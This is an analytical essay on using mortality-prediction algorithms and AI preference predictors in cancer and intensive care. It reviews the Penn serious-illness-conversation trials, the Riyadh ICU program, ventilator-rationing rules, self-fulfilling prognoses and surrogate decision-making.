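The best-studied system comes from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, fitted models to the records of 18,567 patients and tested them on 7,958 others. The version Penn adopted uses gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before.

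The model uses 559 inputs, all already in the patient's electronic record. They include age, sex and how often doctors have recorded each of 31 kinds of illness. For the 100 most common laboratory tests, they also include results such as the latest, lowest and highest. The most informative inputs were the latest level of albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness, and the number of cancer diagnoses on file. Physician's Weekly points out that the model leaves out the stage of the cancer and the doctor's rating of how well the patient can get about. Only about a quarter of patients had that rating on record.

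In the Penn trial, the weekly routine went like this:

1. On Thursday morning the model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for every patient with an appointment the following week.
2. Each clinician received an email comparing the number of serious illness conversations they had recently held with their colleagues' numbers. It linked to a list of up to six patients, those with the highest risks, and left out anyone below 10 per cent.
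3. The clinician could tick a box to cancel the reminder for any patient on the list.
4. Otherwise, a text message on the morning of the appointment suggested considering the conversation, unless the patient had had one in the past two months.

The clinician could still ignore the text. The patient received nothing.

### What the reminders changed

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested this routine at nine clinics with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the clinics started without the system and groups of them switched to it in random order every four weeks. Comparing clinics that have switched with those still waiting lets researchers separate the system's effect from changes that affect every clinic. A simple before-and-after study, like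 the one of TriageGO at Yale, does this much less well.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the trial for 40 weeks, by which time it included 20,506 patients.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients' appointments with a conversation, first results | 3.6% | 15.2% |
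| The same, over 40 weeks | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Other patients' appointments with a conversation, over 40 weeks | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who had cancer drugs in their last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |

Conversations with flagged patients became about four times as common, and most of the increase lasted. Clinicians in the comparison periods already got weekly emails about their own and their colleagues' numbers, so the increase probably came mainly from the list and the texts.

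Surprisingly, conversations also tripled among patients whom the model had not flagged (third row). These patients accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations held under the new system. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about prognosis and began doing it for everyone. This is good for patients, but it means that the model's selection of patients explains less of the result than it appears to from the headline figures.

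The effect on treatment is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the odds of receiving chemotherapy or a checkpoint inhibitor (a type of immunotherapy) in the last two weeks of life fell by three quarters. The raw percentage of patients receiving such treatment fell by only about 30 per cent, and only 24 people in the comparison group had it. Among flagged patients alone, the difference could easily be due to chance. Deaths in hospital, stays in intensive care and use of hospices did not change.

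Manz and colleagues did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, or whether people got the care they wanted. Less chemotherapy near death is an imperfect proxy for that. When Takvorian and colleagues later sent high-risk patients at Penn a short questionnaire, 62 per cent of those who answered were willing to go through "everything" for the chance of a longer life. A conversation that led one of these patients to have more treatment would have succeeded, but it would count against the system in the table.

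### One hundred flagged patients

Before the trial, the Penn researchers ran the model silently on 24,582 patients, flagging anyone with a risk of 40 per cent or more. Physician's Weekly reports an AUC of 0.89 and a positive predictive value of 45.2 per cent, meaning that 45.2 per cent of flagged patients had the predicted outcome. The trial used a threshold of 10 per cent, which flags many more people.

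| | Threshold of 40% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 2.5% | 11% |
| Of 100 flagged patients, number who die | 45 | 35 |
| Of 100 flagged patients, number who do not | 55 | 65 |
| Share of all deaths that are among flagged patients | about 27% | 56% |

The first column counts deaths within 180 days and the second counts deaths by the end of the trial's follow-up, so the comparison is rough. At either threshold, most of the people the model flags as likely to die soon are still alive at the end of the period.

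Whether that matters depends on what happens to them. Let B be the good done by a timely conversation with someone who is about to die, and C the harm done by the same conversation with someone who is not. At the lower threshold, flagging 100 patients does more good than harm if

35B > 65C,

so B has to be a little less than twice C. That seems an easy test to pass. A patient who lives another five years has lost half an hour and perhaps had a bad evening, and may have gained something too, since Manz and colleagues consider these conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer. In an earlier randomised trial, patients whose clinicians had the conversation guide became less anxious and depressed. For many of the 65, then, C may be zero or even negative.

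If a hospital used the same flags to stop treatment, C would include the months or years of life that some of those 65 people lost. The model would be just as accurate, but using it this way would be indefensible. Survival scores that limit treatment therefore need far stronger evidence. In an editorial on the silent test, John Kang and co-authors similarly suggested that clinicians might prefer to use the model for conservative interventions such as conversations.

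Clinicians also screen out some of the false positives. In the 2019 study, 15 clinicians reviewed lists of patients whose predicted risk of death was at least 30 per cent. Of the patients they assessed, they judged about 59 per cent suitable for a conversation that week. The patients they chose had almost the same average risk as those they passed over (67 and 64 per cent), so the clinicians were relying on something other than the forecast. This may have been tact, or the avoidance that the system is supposed to overcome.

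### Patients the model misses

During the trial, the model never flagged 622 of the 1,417 patients who died, so a clinic that relied on its list alone would miss a large share of the people it most wanted to reach. The model also works much better for some diseases than others. In the silent test, its AUC was 0.96 for breast cancer and 0.74 for cancers of the brain and nervous system.

Clinicians at Penn evidently did not treat it that way, since they talked to more unflagged patients than before. Clinicians' own selection also misses patients, and not at random. The paper on the ALERT tool describes clinicians assuming that patients from minority groups would not want such a conversation. At Penn, the system had a larger effect on patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, than on other patients. The share of Medicaid patients' appointments that included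 a conversation rose from 0.9 to 5.2 per cent. A rule that lists patients regardless of who seems likely to welcome the subject can correct for such assumptions, which is a good argument for having software select patients.

Lowering the threshold further would identify more of the patients who die, but it would also lengthen the list, and oncologists already take no action on most of the patients on it. Among patients who died after their clinic had adopted the system, 31.4 per cent had had a recorded conversation, up from 19.5 per cent. Because more than two thirds had not, what happens after the text arrives is a larger problem than where the threshold is set.

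### Does the forecast matter, or only the reminder?

In principle, a better forecast could change what a doctor does without repeated reminders. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, using 51 oncologists and three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live, then saw an estimate supposedly from a machine-learning model. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points from 55 per cent, but the share recommending a conversation about future care changed by only 1.3 points, and the share recommending palliative care by only 0.7. Palliative care is specialist treatment of symptoms and distress, which patients can have alongside cancer treatment.

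These answers were about imaginary people, but they fit the reasons for avoiding the subject. A more accurate prediction doesn't give a doctor more time or reduce the fear of upsetting a patient.

More reminders have brought limited gains. Takvorian and colleagues randomised clinical teams and 4,450 high-risk patients at Penn, where the text messages had become routine. With the texts alone, 11.2 per cent of patients had a documented conversation within six months. Adding either weekly comparisons with colleagues or a three-question survey sent to patients beforehand made no real difference, with 11.5 per cent in each group. Adding both brought the figure to 14.1 per cent, a barely statistically significant increase. Neither palliative-care referrals nor aggressive treatment near death changed significantly.

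HealthDay's *Patient-, Clinician-Directed Nudges Increase Rates of Serious Illness Conversations in Oncology Setting* (2026) describes a trial from June 2026 in which Manz and colleagues selected patients without a mortality model, choosing those about to start a treatment that doctors associate with a poor prognosis. The documented conversation rate was 10.7 per cent with no prompt, 10.6 per cent when only the patient got one, 16.7 per cent when only the clinician did, and 17.3 per cent when both did. A simple rule about treatments was enough to make prompting worthwhile. Nobody has compared such a rule directly with the Penn model, so it is hard to know how much the model's 559 inputs add.

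### Referral unless somebody objects

Another approach is to start a palliative care referral without waiting for the oncologist to act. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, randomised 15 community clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. The algorithm used rules based on national guidelines to score how much each patient needed palliative care, and did not predict death. In seven of the clinics, the oncologist received a message proposing a referral and had 48 hours to refuse, and was asked to give a reason for refusing. If the oncologist did nothing, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

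Oncologists let about 90 per cent of the referrals stand, and 63 per cent of the patients who could then be offered a visit agreed to one. Within 12 weeks, 44 per cent of patients in these clinics had seen a palliative-care specialist, against 8 per cent in the other clinics. Among those who died, 6 of 92 received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 in the other clinics. Patients did not report a better quality of life or feel more heard and understood, but only 78 completed a later survey, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

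This approach is far more likely than a text message to lead to action, and it gives the patient a real chance to say no. The drawback is that the subject first comes up in a phone call from a stranger with a script. That seems acceptable for an offer of help with symptoms, but it would be a poor way to begin the conversation about dying.

The Mayo Clinic uses a model to find hospital patients who may benefit from palliative care. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion* reports that timely referrals rose by 44 per cent in a randomised trial and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25 per cent. A member of the palliative-care team checks the model's output before it reaches the ward. Jacob Strand, who chairs palliative care there, found that ward staff were sceptical of recommendations when his team had not first built a relationship with them.

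### Talking to satisfy a prompt

The Penn emails compared clinicians by how many conversations they recorded, and a conversation counted if the clinician filled in a template. A hurried doctor could ask two questions, complete the form and move up the ranking. The same problem is worse when an insurer's doctor signs off a refusal without reading the file.

There is some evidence against this suspicion. Clinicians did not act on most prompts, which would be unlikely if they were filling in forms to please a manager. In the 2026 trial, the researchers also searched the free text of doctors' notes, which was not part of the template count. The rate of recorded conversations there was 22.6 per cent without prompts and 32.5 per cent with both, so clinicians were apparently talking more as well as documenting more.

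None of this shows that the conversations were any good. Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026), in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, reviewed 51 studies of prompts to clinicians. In the randomised trials they pooled, prompts roughly doubled the odds of a documented discussion (odds ratio 2.20), but they rated none of the randomised trials as having a low risk of bias. Only two of the 51 studies measured the quality of communication, and both found an improvement. A clinic could easily ask patients afterwards whether they had felt listened to, and send doctors those results instead of the number of templates.

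### A prognosis the patient has not heard

At Penn, the model estimated the chance of death for every eligible patient with an appointment, and the ethics board waived consent because it judged the risk minimal. Some of these patients would presumably be shocked to learn that a computer had estimated their chances of surviving the year and sent their doctor a text about it.

Defenders of algorithms that predict death usually argue that doctors have always privately estimated how long their patients will live. The surprise question also produces an unspoken prognosis, and relying on a less accurate estimate does not show a patient more respect. This argument is persuasive as long as the estimate stays between the patient and the doctor, but a computed score is easier to store and copy than a hunch, and others may use it for something else. The plaintiffs in the naviHealth case say that a forecast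 that could have helped families plan was used to set the date when payment stopped. A patient who consents to a score that prompts a conversation should not be taken to have consented to uses like that.

Mortality scores are also spreading faster than the checks on them. In *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) tested a mortality index from the records company Epic that various medical centres already use. They knew of no earlier independent validation. In October 2026, researchers described a model that estimates cancer patients' survival from a single photograph of the face. One of its developers, Raymond Mak, thinks doctors are unlikely to use it to limit treatment, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *AI tool predicts cancer survival chances with single face photo, study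 finds*. An outside expert said it was not ready for clinical use. Still, a rule that protected only medical records would not stop anyone from using such a model on a photograph.

The evidence that patients want to be told their score is only moderate. In Takvorian's survey, 88 per cent of those who replied wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, but about half of the patients did not reply, and the survey did not ask about computed risks. The score is also unreliable. In the silent test, the model overestimated the risk for patients it scored above 10 per cent, the group that the trial flagged. A woman who hears "40 per cent" may take it as a fact about her own body, when it describes people with similar blood tests and leaves out the stage of her cancer.

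A reasonable policy would be to tell all patients in advance that the clinic uses such a model, and to answer truthfully if they ask why the doctor is raising the subject now. The doctor can offer the predicted risk, and explain its limits, to those who want it. Asking only flagged patients for consent would reveal the result, so the clinic would have to ask everybody, perhaps at registration.

Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies, including the Penn follow-up, in *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*. The studies rarely described consent to the use of AI or discussed autonomy in any depth, and most gave patients no explanation of the model. Peerawong and colleagues recommend explicit consent and a right to choose care without AI. At Penn, a patient who chose this would rely on the oncologist to notice, without a prompt, when to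 talk about end-of-life wishes. That worked badly, but a patient who knows this can still prefer it.

They also found no clear sign that patients had helped to design any of the tools or set their thresholds, which is strange for a model of this kind. Statisticians can count how many of 100 flagged patients will live, but people who have had the conversation would know better how much harm it does to have it too early.

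## Life support: survival scores and predictions of a patient's wishes

Penn's reminders can lead to a conversation only while the patient can still talk. Many patients in intensive care are sedated with a breathing tube in place, so doctors and relatives have to decide whether to continue life support. Somebody else may also need the bed, which makes this both an allocation decision and an intimate one. The proportionality principle then gives conflicting guidance, because it favours algorithms for allocation and people for intimate decisions.

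### The "death computer"

Intensive care units have scored patients for decades. The best-known score, APACHE II, combines age, long-term illness and routine measurements such as temperature and heart rate into a number from 0 to 71, where a higher number means a higher risk of death. In *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine*, Fischer, Brothers and colleagues (2016) consider the score too imprecise to justify stopping one person's treatment.

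The Riyadh Intensive Care Program, from the 1990s, was meant to make predictions for individual patients. Its developers worked in England but named it after the Saudi capital, where they had collected data. *Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) describes how the software took a patient's APACHE II score every day, corrected it for how many organs had failed and for how long, and compared it with the previous day's. It predicted death from the rate of change and a fixed threshold. This makes medical sense because someone who is very ill on arrival may recover, while someone who keeps getting worse despite several days of full treatment probably won't.

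As a stand-in for cost, the program also used the Therapeutic Intervention Scoring System, which rates how much treatment and nursing a patient needs. It combined this score with the patient's prognosis in what its developers called a "cost-performance profile", intended to show when the cost of treatment was out of proportion to the chance of survival. Fischer and colleagues report a claimed accuracy of 99.9 per cent.

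When German hospitals introduced the program, doctors, professional societies, ethicists and politicians argued over what critics called the "death computer". Critics mainly objected that it brought economics into decisions to withdraw treatment. The developers advised extreme caution with any computer system that predicts death, but they also thought that treating hopeless cases wasted scarce resources and demoralised nurses and relatives. René Chang, one of the main developers, said that staff who received a prediction should first check the data for errors, then try any remaining treatment that might make a substantial difference. They should start discussing withdrawal with the family only if that failed or there was nothing left to try.

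### What the accuracy figures meant

In early tests, the program never wrongly predicted that a patient would die. Chang and Bihari tested it on 831 patients without showing its predictions to the doctors treating them, and it correctly predicted 109 of the 290 deaths. In a separate comparison on 227 patients, between 11 and 17 per cent of the doctors' and nurses' early predictions of death were false, while none of the program's were. But 109 correct predictions in a row don't establish that the program is always right. Even if one in 40 of its predictions of death were wrong, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting 109 right in a row.

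*Identification of futility in intensive-care* (Atkinson, 1994) does report errors in daily predictions for a larger series of 3,600 patients. The top row of this table comes from the paper, and the other rows are calculated from its percentages.

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicted death | 131 | 6 |
| Program did not predict death | about 429 | about 3,034 |

The program had a specificity of 99.8 per cent, meaning that it wrongly predicted death for 0.2 per cent of the survivors. The claim of 99.9 per cent accuracy probably rested on specificity too. High specificity was easy to achieve because most survivors were never close to a prediction of death. The patient's family needs to know how often a prediction of death is right, and the program's were right 95.6 per cent of the time. Of the six people whose deaths it wrongly predicted, two died later and four were alive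 with a good quality of life.

Results elsewhere were worse, and the program eventually failed. Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, ran the program on the records of 1,155 patients. It predicted only 14.8 per cent of the deaths (about 31 of 209) and made three false predictions. Jacobs and colleagues suspected that a change in their antibiotic policy might explain the three. If so, any model fitted to old records could have the same problem, because better treatment can make a once-fatal pattern survivable. According to Fischer and colleagues, up to 41 per cent of the patients the program expected to die survived in some later studies, and at least one German study found that experienced clinicians predicted just as well.

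At Guy's Hospital in London, Chang and Bihari found that the 136 patients predicted to die had accounted for 16.7 per cent of the unit's spending. They calculated that stopping treatment on the day of the prediction would have saved £745,213, enough to treat 500 people after uncomplicated heart surgery. Atkinson, apparently working from much the same patients, put the effective cost of intensive care at £129,651 per survivor. A health service may reasonably ask whether it could do more good with that money. The answer depends on how much the money would help other patients, and doesn't affect whether the treatment was good for the four people who went home and lived well.

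### The last bed and the patient in it

Suppose a woman of 70 with severe pneumonia has a 15 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator. If p is that chance, V the value to her of the life she would go back to, and C the burden of treatment, then ventilation benefits her as long as

pV > C.

A survival score estimates only p, while V and C depend on her. If she badly wants to see a grandchild born, a 15 per cent chance may be well worth two weeks of tubes and sedation. If she dreads ending up in a nursing home more than she dreads dying, even a 60 per cent chance might not be worth it.

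Now suppose there is one ventilator left, and a man with a 70 per cent chance also needs it. On most views he should get it, but ventilation would still benefit her as much as it would have the day before. A doctor who told her family that it was pointless would be giving them the wrong reason for withholding it. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a high score might put someone at the front of the queue for a treatment he would refuse.

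A study from São Paulo shows doctors treating these as separate questions. Ramos, Perondi and colleagues (2016), in *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, tested an algorithm for intensive-care admission at the largest hospital complex in South America. The requesting doctor answers four questions:

- Does the patient need active treatment, such as ventilation, or only close monitoring?
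- How serious are the patient's existing illnesses?
- How independent was the patient in everyday life?
- Does the doctor expect the patient to survive, and if so with severe disabilities?

From the answers the software assigns a priority from 1 (highest) to 4 (lowest).

Nine senior physicians assessed forty vignettes based on real patients. They gave each patient a priority by intuition and also answered the four questions, without seeing the priority the software computed from their answers. Two physicians' intuitive priorities typically matched in 49 per cent of cases, while their computed priorities matched in 64 per cent. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.61. So the algorithm made the physicians more consistent, mainly by breaking the judgement into parts. The computed priorities also agreed more closely than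 the intuitive ones with those of two of the investigators, who had the full records (0.72 against 0.62), but that difference could be due to chance. The physicians agreed least on the fourth question, the forecast, which is the part that most resembles a survival score (kappa 0.52).

The physicians also said whether they would admit each patient if beds were plentiful, and whether they would give that patient the last bed.

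| Priority from the algorithm | Suitable for intensive care if beds are plentiful | Would get the last bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 94% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 16.8% |

In at least 78 of the 155 judgements about patients in the lowest group, priority 4, a physician thought intensive care appropriate but would not have given that patient the last bed. A hospital that read "priority 4" as "treatment will not help" would be wrong about half the time by its own doctors' standards.

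German medical societies kept the two questions apart in their pandemic guidance, published a year before Germany passed a triage statute. In the flow chart from AWMF's *Zuteilung intensivmedizinscher Ressourcen im Kontext der COVID 19 Pandemie* (2021), doctors first consider whether intensive care has a realistic chance of success, then whether the patient consents or presumably would. Several people then set priorities together among the patients who remain. The Riyadh program's cost-performance profile combined the chance of success with priority-setting and left out the patient's consent.

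### Rationing in stages

Early in the pandemic, hospitals in several countries faced the prospect of more patients than ventilators. Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues (2020), in *An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, proposed a set of steps that doctors could follow on paper:

1. Ask patients what they want. Doctors may be unable to meet a request for treatment, but they must respect a competent refusal.
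2. Give patients whose need is not urgent a trial of less intensive support first.
3. If there is enough equipment for everyone, treat equal needs equally, which usually means first come, first served.
4. If there is not, give priority to patients who are likely to survive and need the equipment only briefly.
5. If that still leaves too many patients, apply a second rule that the society has chosen.

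For the fourth step they define a "resource adjusted probability ratio":

RAPR = chance of survival ÷ (expected length of treatment ÷ average length of treatment).

In their example, a patient with a 50 per cent chance of survival who will need ten days, where the average is five, has a RAPR of 25 per cent. Because the ratio divides by time, ranking patients by it saves the most lives per ventilator-day, provided somebody is always waiting for the next free machine. To see why, suppose a hospital has D ventilator-days and treats only patients who each have a survival chance p and need d days. It can treat D/d patients, and pD/d of them survive. If the average stay is a days, the RAPR is pa/d, so the number of survivors is (D/a) × RAPR, which is proportional to the RAPR.

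The ratio can give priority to patients with a worse chance of survival. With 100 ventilator-days, the hospital could treat ten patients like the one in the example, of whom five would survive, or twenty patients who each have only a 30 per cent chance but need the average five days, of whom six would survive. Despite its name, the ratio is not a probability. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of survival who needs half the average time scores 180 per cent. Savulescu and colleagues suggest cut-offs such as 80 per cent for high priority and 10 per cent for low, but they state them as chances of survival, so a hospital would have to work out how to apply them to the ratio.

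The fifth step involves open disagreement about values. A society might hold a lottery, compare how long and how well patients would live afterwards, favour health workers or the young, or give people with uncertain prospects a fixed period of treatment. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, illustrate the choice with two patients who need the same ventilator. Alessandro, a 68-year-old doctor with lung disease, caught the virus from his patients. Jason, an otherwise healthy 52-year-old businessman, caught it while travelling. Jason probably has the better chance of survival and more years ahead of him. A rule that rewarded health workers for the risks they took could still put Alessandro first, and a survival score cannot determine whether that would be right.

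In this scheme the clinician makes the final decision, in consultation with patients, families and colleagues. The clinician has this role because he or she knows the facts, such as how many patients are waiting and how they are doing, whereas defenders of human judgement generally want a person involved to supply the values. Here society sets the values beforehand, so that they don't depend on the conscience or religion of whoever is on duty. That suits rationing, and the scheme deals with the patient's own values in its first step.

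Disabled people's advocates and American officials objected to plans that ranked patients by health. The civil rights office of the US health department warned against denying care because of stereotypes or assessments of quality of life. Official UK guidance suggested considering patients' frailty, measured on the Rockwood scale. *Triage in the Covid 19 Pandemic* (2020) objects that the scale gives great weight to whether people need help with everyday activities, so a cut-off could exclude someone mainly for needing that help. A man with cerebral palsy may need help getting dressed but have healthy lungs, in which case his need for help is a poor proxy for his chance of survival. Savulescu and colleagues reply that using a characteristic to estimate prognosis is not discrimination unless it systematically disadvantages a group. They also note that the British guidance did not apply frailty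 scores to younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities.

That reply addresses the chance of survival better than it addresses the time a patient needs. If two patients have the same 80 per cent chance, but one needs the average five days and the other needs ten, their ratios are 80 and 40 per cent. A disability that doubles recovery time without making recovery less likely therefore halves a person's priority, which is consistent with the formula's aim of saving the most lives. The dispute is over whether this counts as systematic disadvantage, and better data would not resolve it.

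### How good are the estimates?

The fourth step also needs a decent estimate of survival on the day the patient arrives. Ramos, Dias and Forte (2018), in *Physicians’ ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients*, collected doctors' forecasts for 2,374 referrals to intensive care in Brazil. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.61, not far above guessing, and senior doctors did no better than junior ones. Of the patients whom doctors expected to die, 94.4 per cent did, but so did 34.4 per cent of those they expected to survive without disability. The harder part of rationing is ranking the patients who are not hopeless cases, and the doctors did this poorly.

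Models can predict survival more accurately once treatment is under way. *Disease-Course Adapting Machine Learning Prognostication Models in Elderly Patients* (Jung, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2022) used records of 1,432 COVID-19 patients aged 70 or over, from 151 intensive care units in 26 countries. Its best models reached an AUC of 0.81 for death within 30 days. They clearly outperformed models limited to facts known at admission by including later events that nobody can know when the ambulance arrives, such as when a patient went on a ventilator or started dialysis.

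This favours a time-limited trial, which means giving treatment for a while and then deciding whether to continue. Rußwurm (2025), in *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*, notes that forecasts are unreliable for individuals and suggests that such trials may help doctors avoid inappropriate treatment, especially in older and chronically ill people. A few days of treatment reveal more about the patient's chances and give relatives time to think about what she would have wanted.

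The difficulty comes at the end of the trial, when doctors may have to withdraw the ventilator. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson argue that withdrawing a ventilator is morally no different from withholding it, so doctors should be prepared to take one from a patient who is doing badly and give it to somebody with better prospects. Many doctors and families feel there is a difference. Doctors who cannot bring themselves to withdraw ventilation may become more reluctant to start it, and some of the patients they turn away would have recovered.

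### When a prediction causes the death

Acting on a survival score can make it look accurate. If doctors stop treatment because a patient's score is low, the patient dies, and the death goes into the records as a correct prediction. Ending stays on the day nH Predict forecast could make its forecasts look accurate in the same way.

Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 10 per cent chance of survival, but 30 of them would live with full treatment. Doctors trust the score and stop treating 80 of them, all of whom die. Of the 20 they continue to treat, 6 survive. The hospital's records now show 6 per cent survival, so the score looks slightly too optimistic. A statistician updates it, and the next 100 similar patients get an estimate of 6 per cent. The lower estimate leads doctors to stop treating 90 of them.

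| | First 100 patients | Next 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 10% | 6% |
| Would survive if all had treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Doctors stop treatment | 80 | 90 |
| Actually survive | 6 | 3 |

If s is the true chance of survival with treatment and w is the share of patients from whom doctors withdraw treatment, the recorded survival rate is s(1 − w). As w approaches 1, the recorded rate approaches zero, whatever s is. More data would not correct the error, because each new batch of patients seems to confirm it.

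Doctors' own forecasts appear to influence treatment. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* found that doctors withdrew ventilators, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure more often when the physician had put the chance of survival below 10 per cent. Nurses' forecasts showed no such link. The link with physicians' forecasts was stronger for patients whose organs were less impaired. This does not prove that the forecasts caused any deaths, since the physicians may have noticed something that the organ measurements missed. But a hospital cannot tell from its death rate whether pessimistic forecasts contributed to deaths or only predicted them correctly.

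The tests of the Riyadh program were only partly protected against self-fulfilling predictions. Chang and Bihari kept the predictions from the doctors, so the program could not have caused the deaths it predicted. But the doctors still had their own views, and in the series that Jacobs and colleagues studied, consultants had considered the outcome hopeless for 115 of the 209 patients who died. If they scaled back treatment for any of those patients, and the program had also predicted death, the deaths would have counted as correct predictions. If the doctors in Atkinson's series had acted on the program's predictions, the six survivors would presumably have died too, and the program would have been counted as correct in all 137 cases.

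Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, accept that machine learning could make the problem worse. They suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, and learning from cases where doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast. This works in the example, because 6 of the 20 patients who got full treatment survived, which matches the true rate of 30 per cent. It is less reliable with real patients, because those whose treatment continues may be fitter than the rest, or have families who insisted. A hospital could at least record, for every death in intensive care, whether staff had withdrawn treatment first and what forecast they had seen, because nobody can make the correction without those two facts.

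### Guessing what the patient would have wanted

Even a perfect survival score would leave V and C blank. When patients cannot speak for themselves and have left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, a relative or other person who should decide as the patient would have.

Surrogates often misjudge what patients would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that asked patients what they would want in imagined situations and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Prince and colleagues cite this review among others and put the error rate at between a third and a half. Elsewhere in the same paper they write that surrogates do no better than chance, but that matches only the worst figure in their range, since a random guess about whether a patient would want a treatment is wrong half the time.

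Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70 per cent of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time. Even a surrogate who remembered perfectly what her husband told her three years earlier could be wrong fairly often about what he would want now.

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Researchers would survey many people about what they would want in various medical situations and record facts such as their age and sex. For an unconscious patient, the model would then estimate how likely people with the same characteristics are to want the treatment. Rid and Wendler intended it to help surrogates who had little other evidence of the patient's wishes.

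In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material by or about the patient, such as their writings and medical records. As Prince and colleagues describe it, the model might predict both which treatment the patient would choose and how much they would want relatives' or doctors' views to count. It would be used only where the patient has lost capacity and other people are already guessing the patient's wishes.

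In June 2026 Prince and colleagues still called the personalised predictor hypothetical, and wrote that research had yet to establish whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. Earp is one of the co-authors, so the paper is unlikely to be biased against the idea. Language models are already capable enough to be tested. Researchers could ask healthy people which choices they would make, then compare how well those choices are predicted by their spouses, their children and a model trained on their writings.

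Such a test would need to measure more than the percentage of correct guesses. Suppose that of 100 unconscious patients, 60 would want life support continued and 40 would want it stopped.

| | Relatives | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 75 |
| Would carry on treating someone who wanted to stop | 24 | 5 |
| Would stop treating someone who wanted to live | 8 | 20 |

In this invented example, the model is more accurate, but using it would result in twelve more people dying against their wishes. The pattern is possible because families often lean towards prolonging life. Prince and colleagues recognise this danger. They hold that a predicted preference should never be the only basis for the decision, and that the patient's future wellbeing should carry particular weight when the prediction is to limit life-sustaining treatment.

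### Is a good guess enough?

The argument for preference predictors begins with the fact that somebody has to guess what an unconscious patient would want. If respecting these patients means giving them the treatment they would have chosen, then using a method that is right more often respects more of them. Meehl's objection to clinicians who preferred their own intuition could also be made to a relative who refuses to look at a better forecast because it came from a computer.

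Critics answer that autonomy means making one's own decisions, not having someone else predict them correctly. This objection is most convincing against predictions based on surveys. If 80 per cent of people like a certain patient would refuse a ventilator, doctors who rely on that figure are acting on the wishes of strangers, and a patient who belongs to the other 20 per cent has no way of showing it. A daughter might say that her father gave up driving the day he first frightened himself, and that he could never stand being a danger or a burden to anyone. She may be wrong about the ventilator, but she is giving a reason that was his, and a brother who remembers him differently can dispute it.

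The personalised version weakens this objection but does not remove it. A model trained on a man's letters and emails might well detect his dread of being a burden. Its output would still be a probability, and nobody could be sure whether it reflected a settled conviction or a single bad week when he wrote a lot. People also form many of these preferences only when someone asks. Nobody had asked the man with cancer what he was afraid of, and he had probably not written it down either, so for patients like him a model would have to supply a view they had never formed.

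This objection also applies to surrogates, who may put their own wishes in place of the patient's without noticing. It therefore suggests discussing a prediction with relatives rather than trusting them blindly. A doctor could tell the family that, going by the patient's letters, he would probably have refused this treatment, and ask whether that sounds like him. If they say no and can explain why, the doctor has information that the model lacked.

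Some patients would prefer their family to decide even if the family is more likely than the model to get their wishes wrong. A woman might care more that her husband chooses her treatment than which treatment he chooses. Prince and colleagues accept that if patients generally felt this way, respect for their autonomy might rule out using the model, or at least using it without the family. The suggestion that the model could also predict this preference is a bit circular, because doctors would be relying on the model to find out whether they may rely on it. It would be better to ask people while they are well, perhaps when they name a surrogate.

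Surrogates can also suffer emotionally from making these decisions. Wendler and Rid's 2011 review found that at least a third did, often for months or longer. A prediction that his mother would not want treatment might relieve a son who fears he is giving up on her too soon. But if he stops her treatment after a computer has put the chance that she wanted to live at 70 per cent, he may live with that knowledge for years. Nobody seems to know which effect would be more common, so a trial of preference predictors should follow the relatives for at least a year as well as measure accuracy.

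### Futility, and who answers for it

The hardest cases are those in which the family wants to continue and the doctors think treatment is futile. Doctors may use "futile" to mean that treatment has almost no chance of working, or that it would at best preserve a life the patient would not value. Prince and colleagues add that doctors sometimes tell patients treatment is futile when the real reason is that it costs too much. Doctors who do this present a decision about resources as a judgement about the patient.

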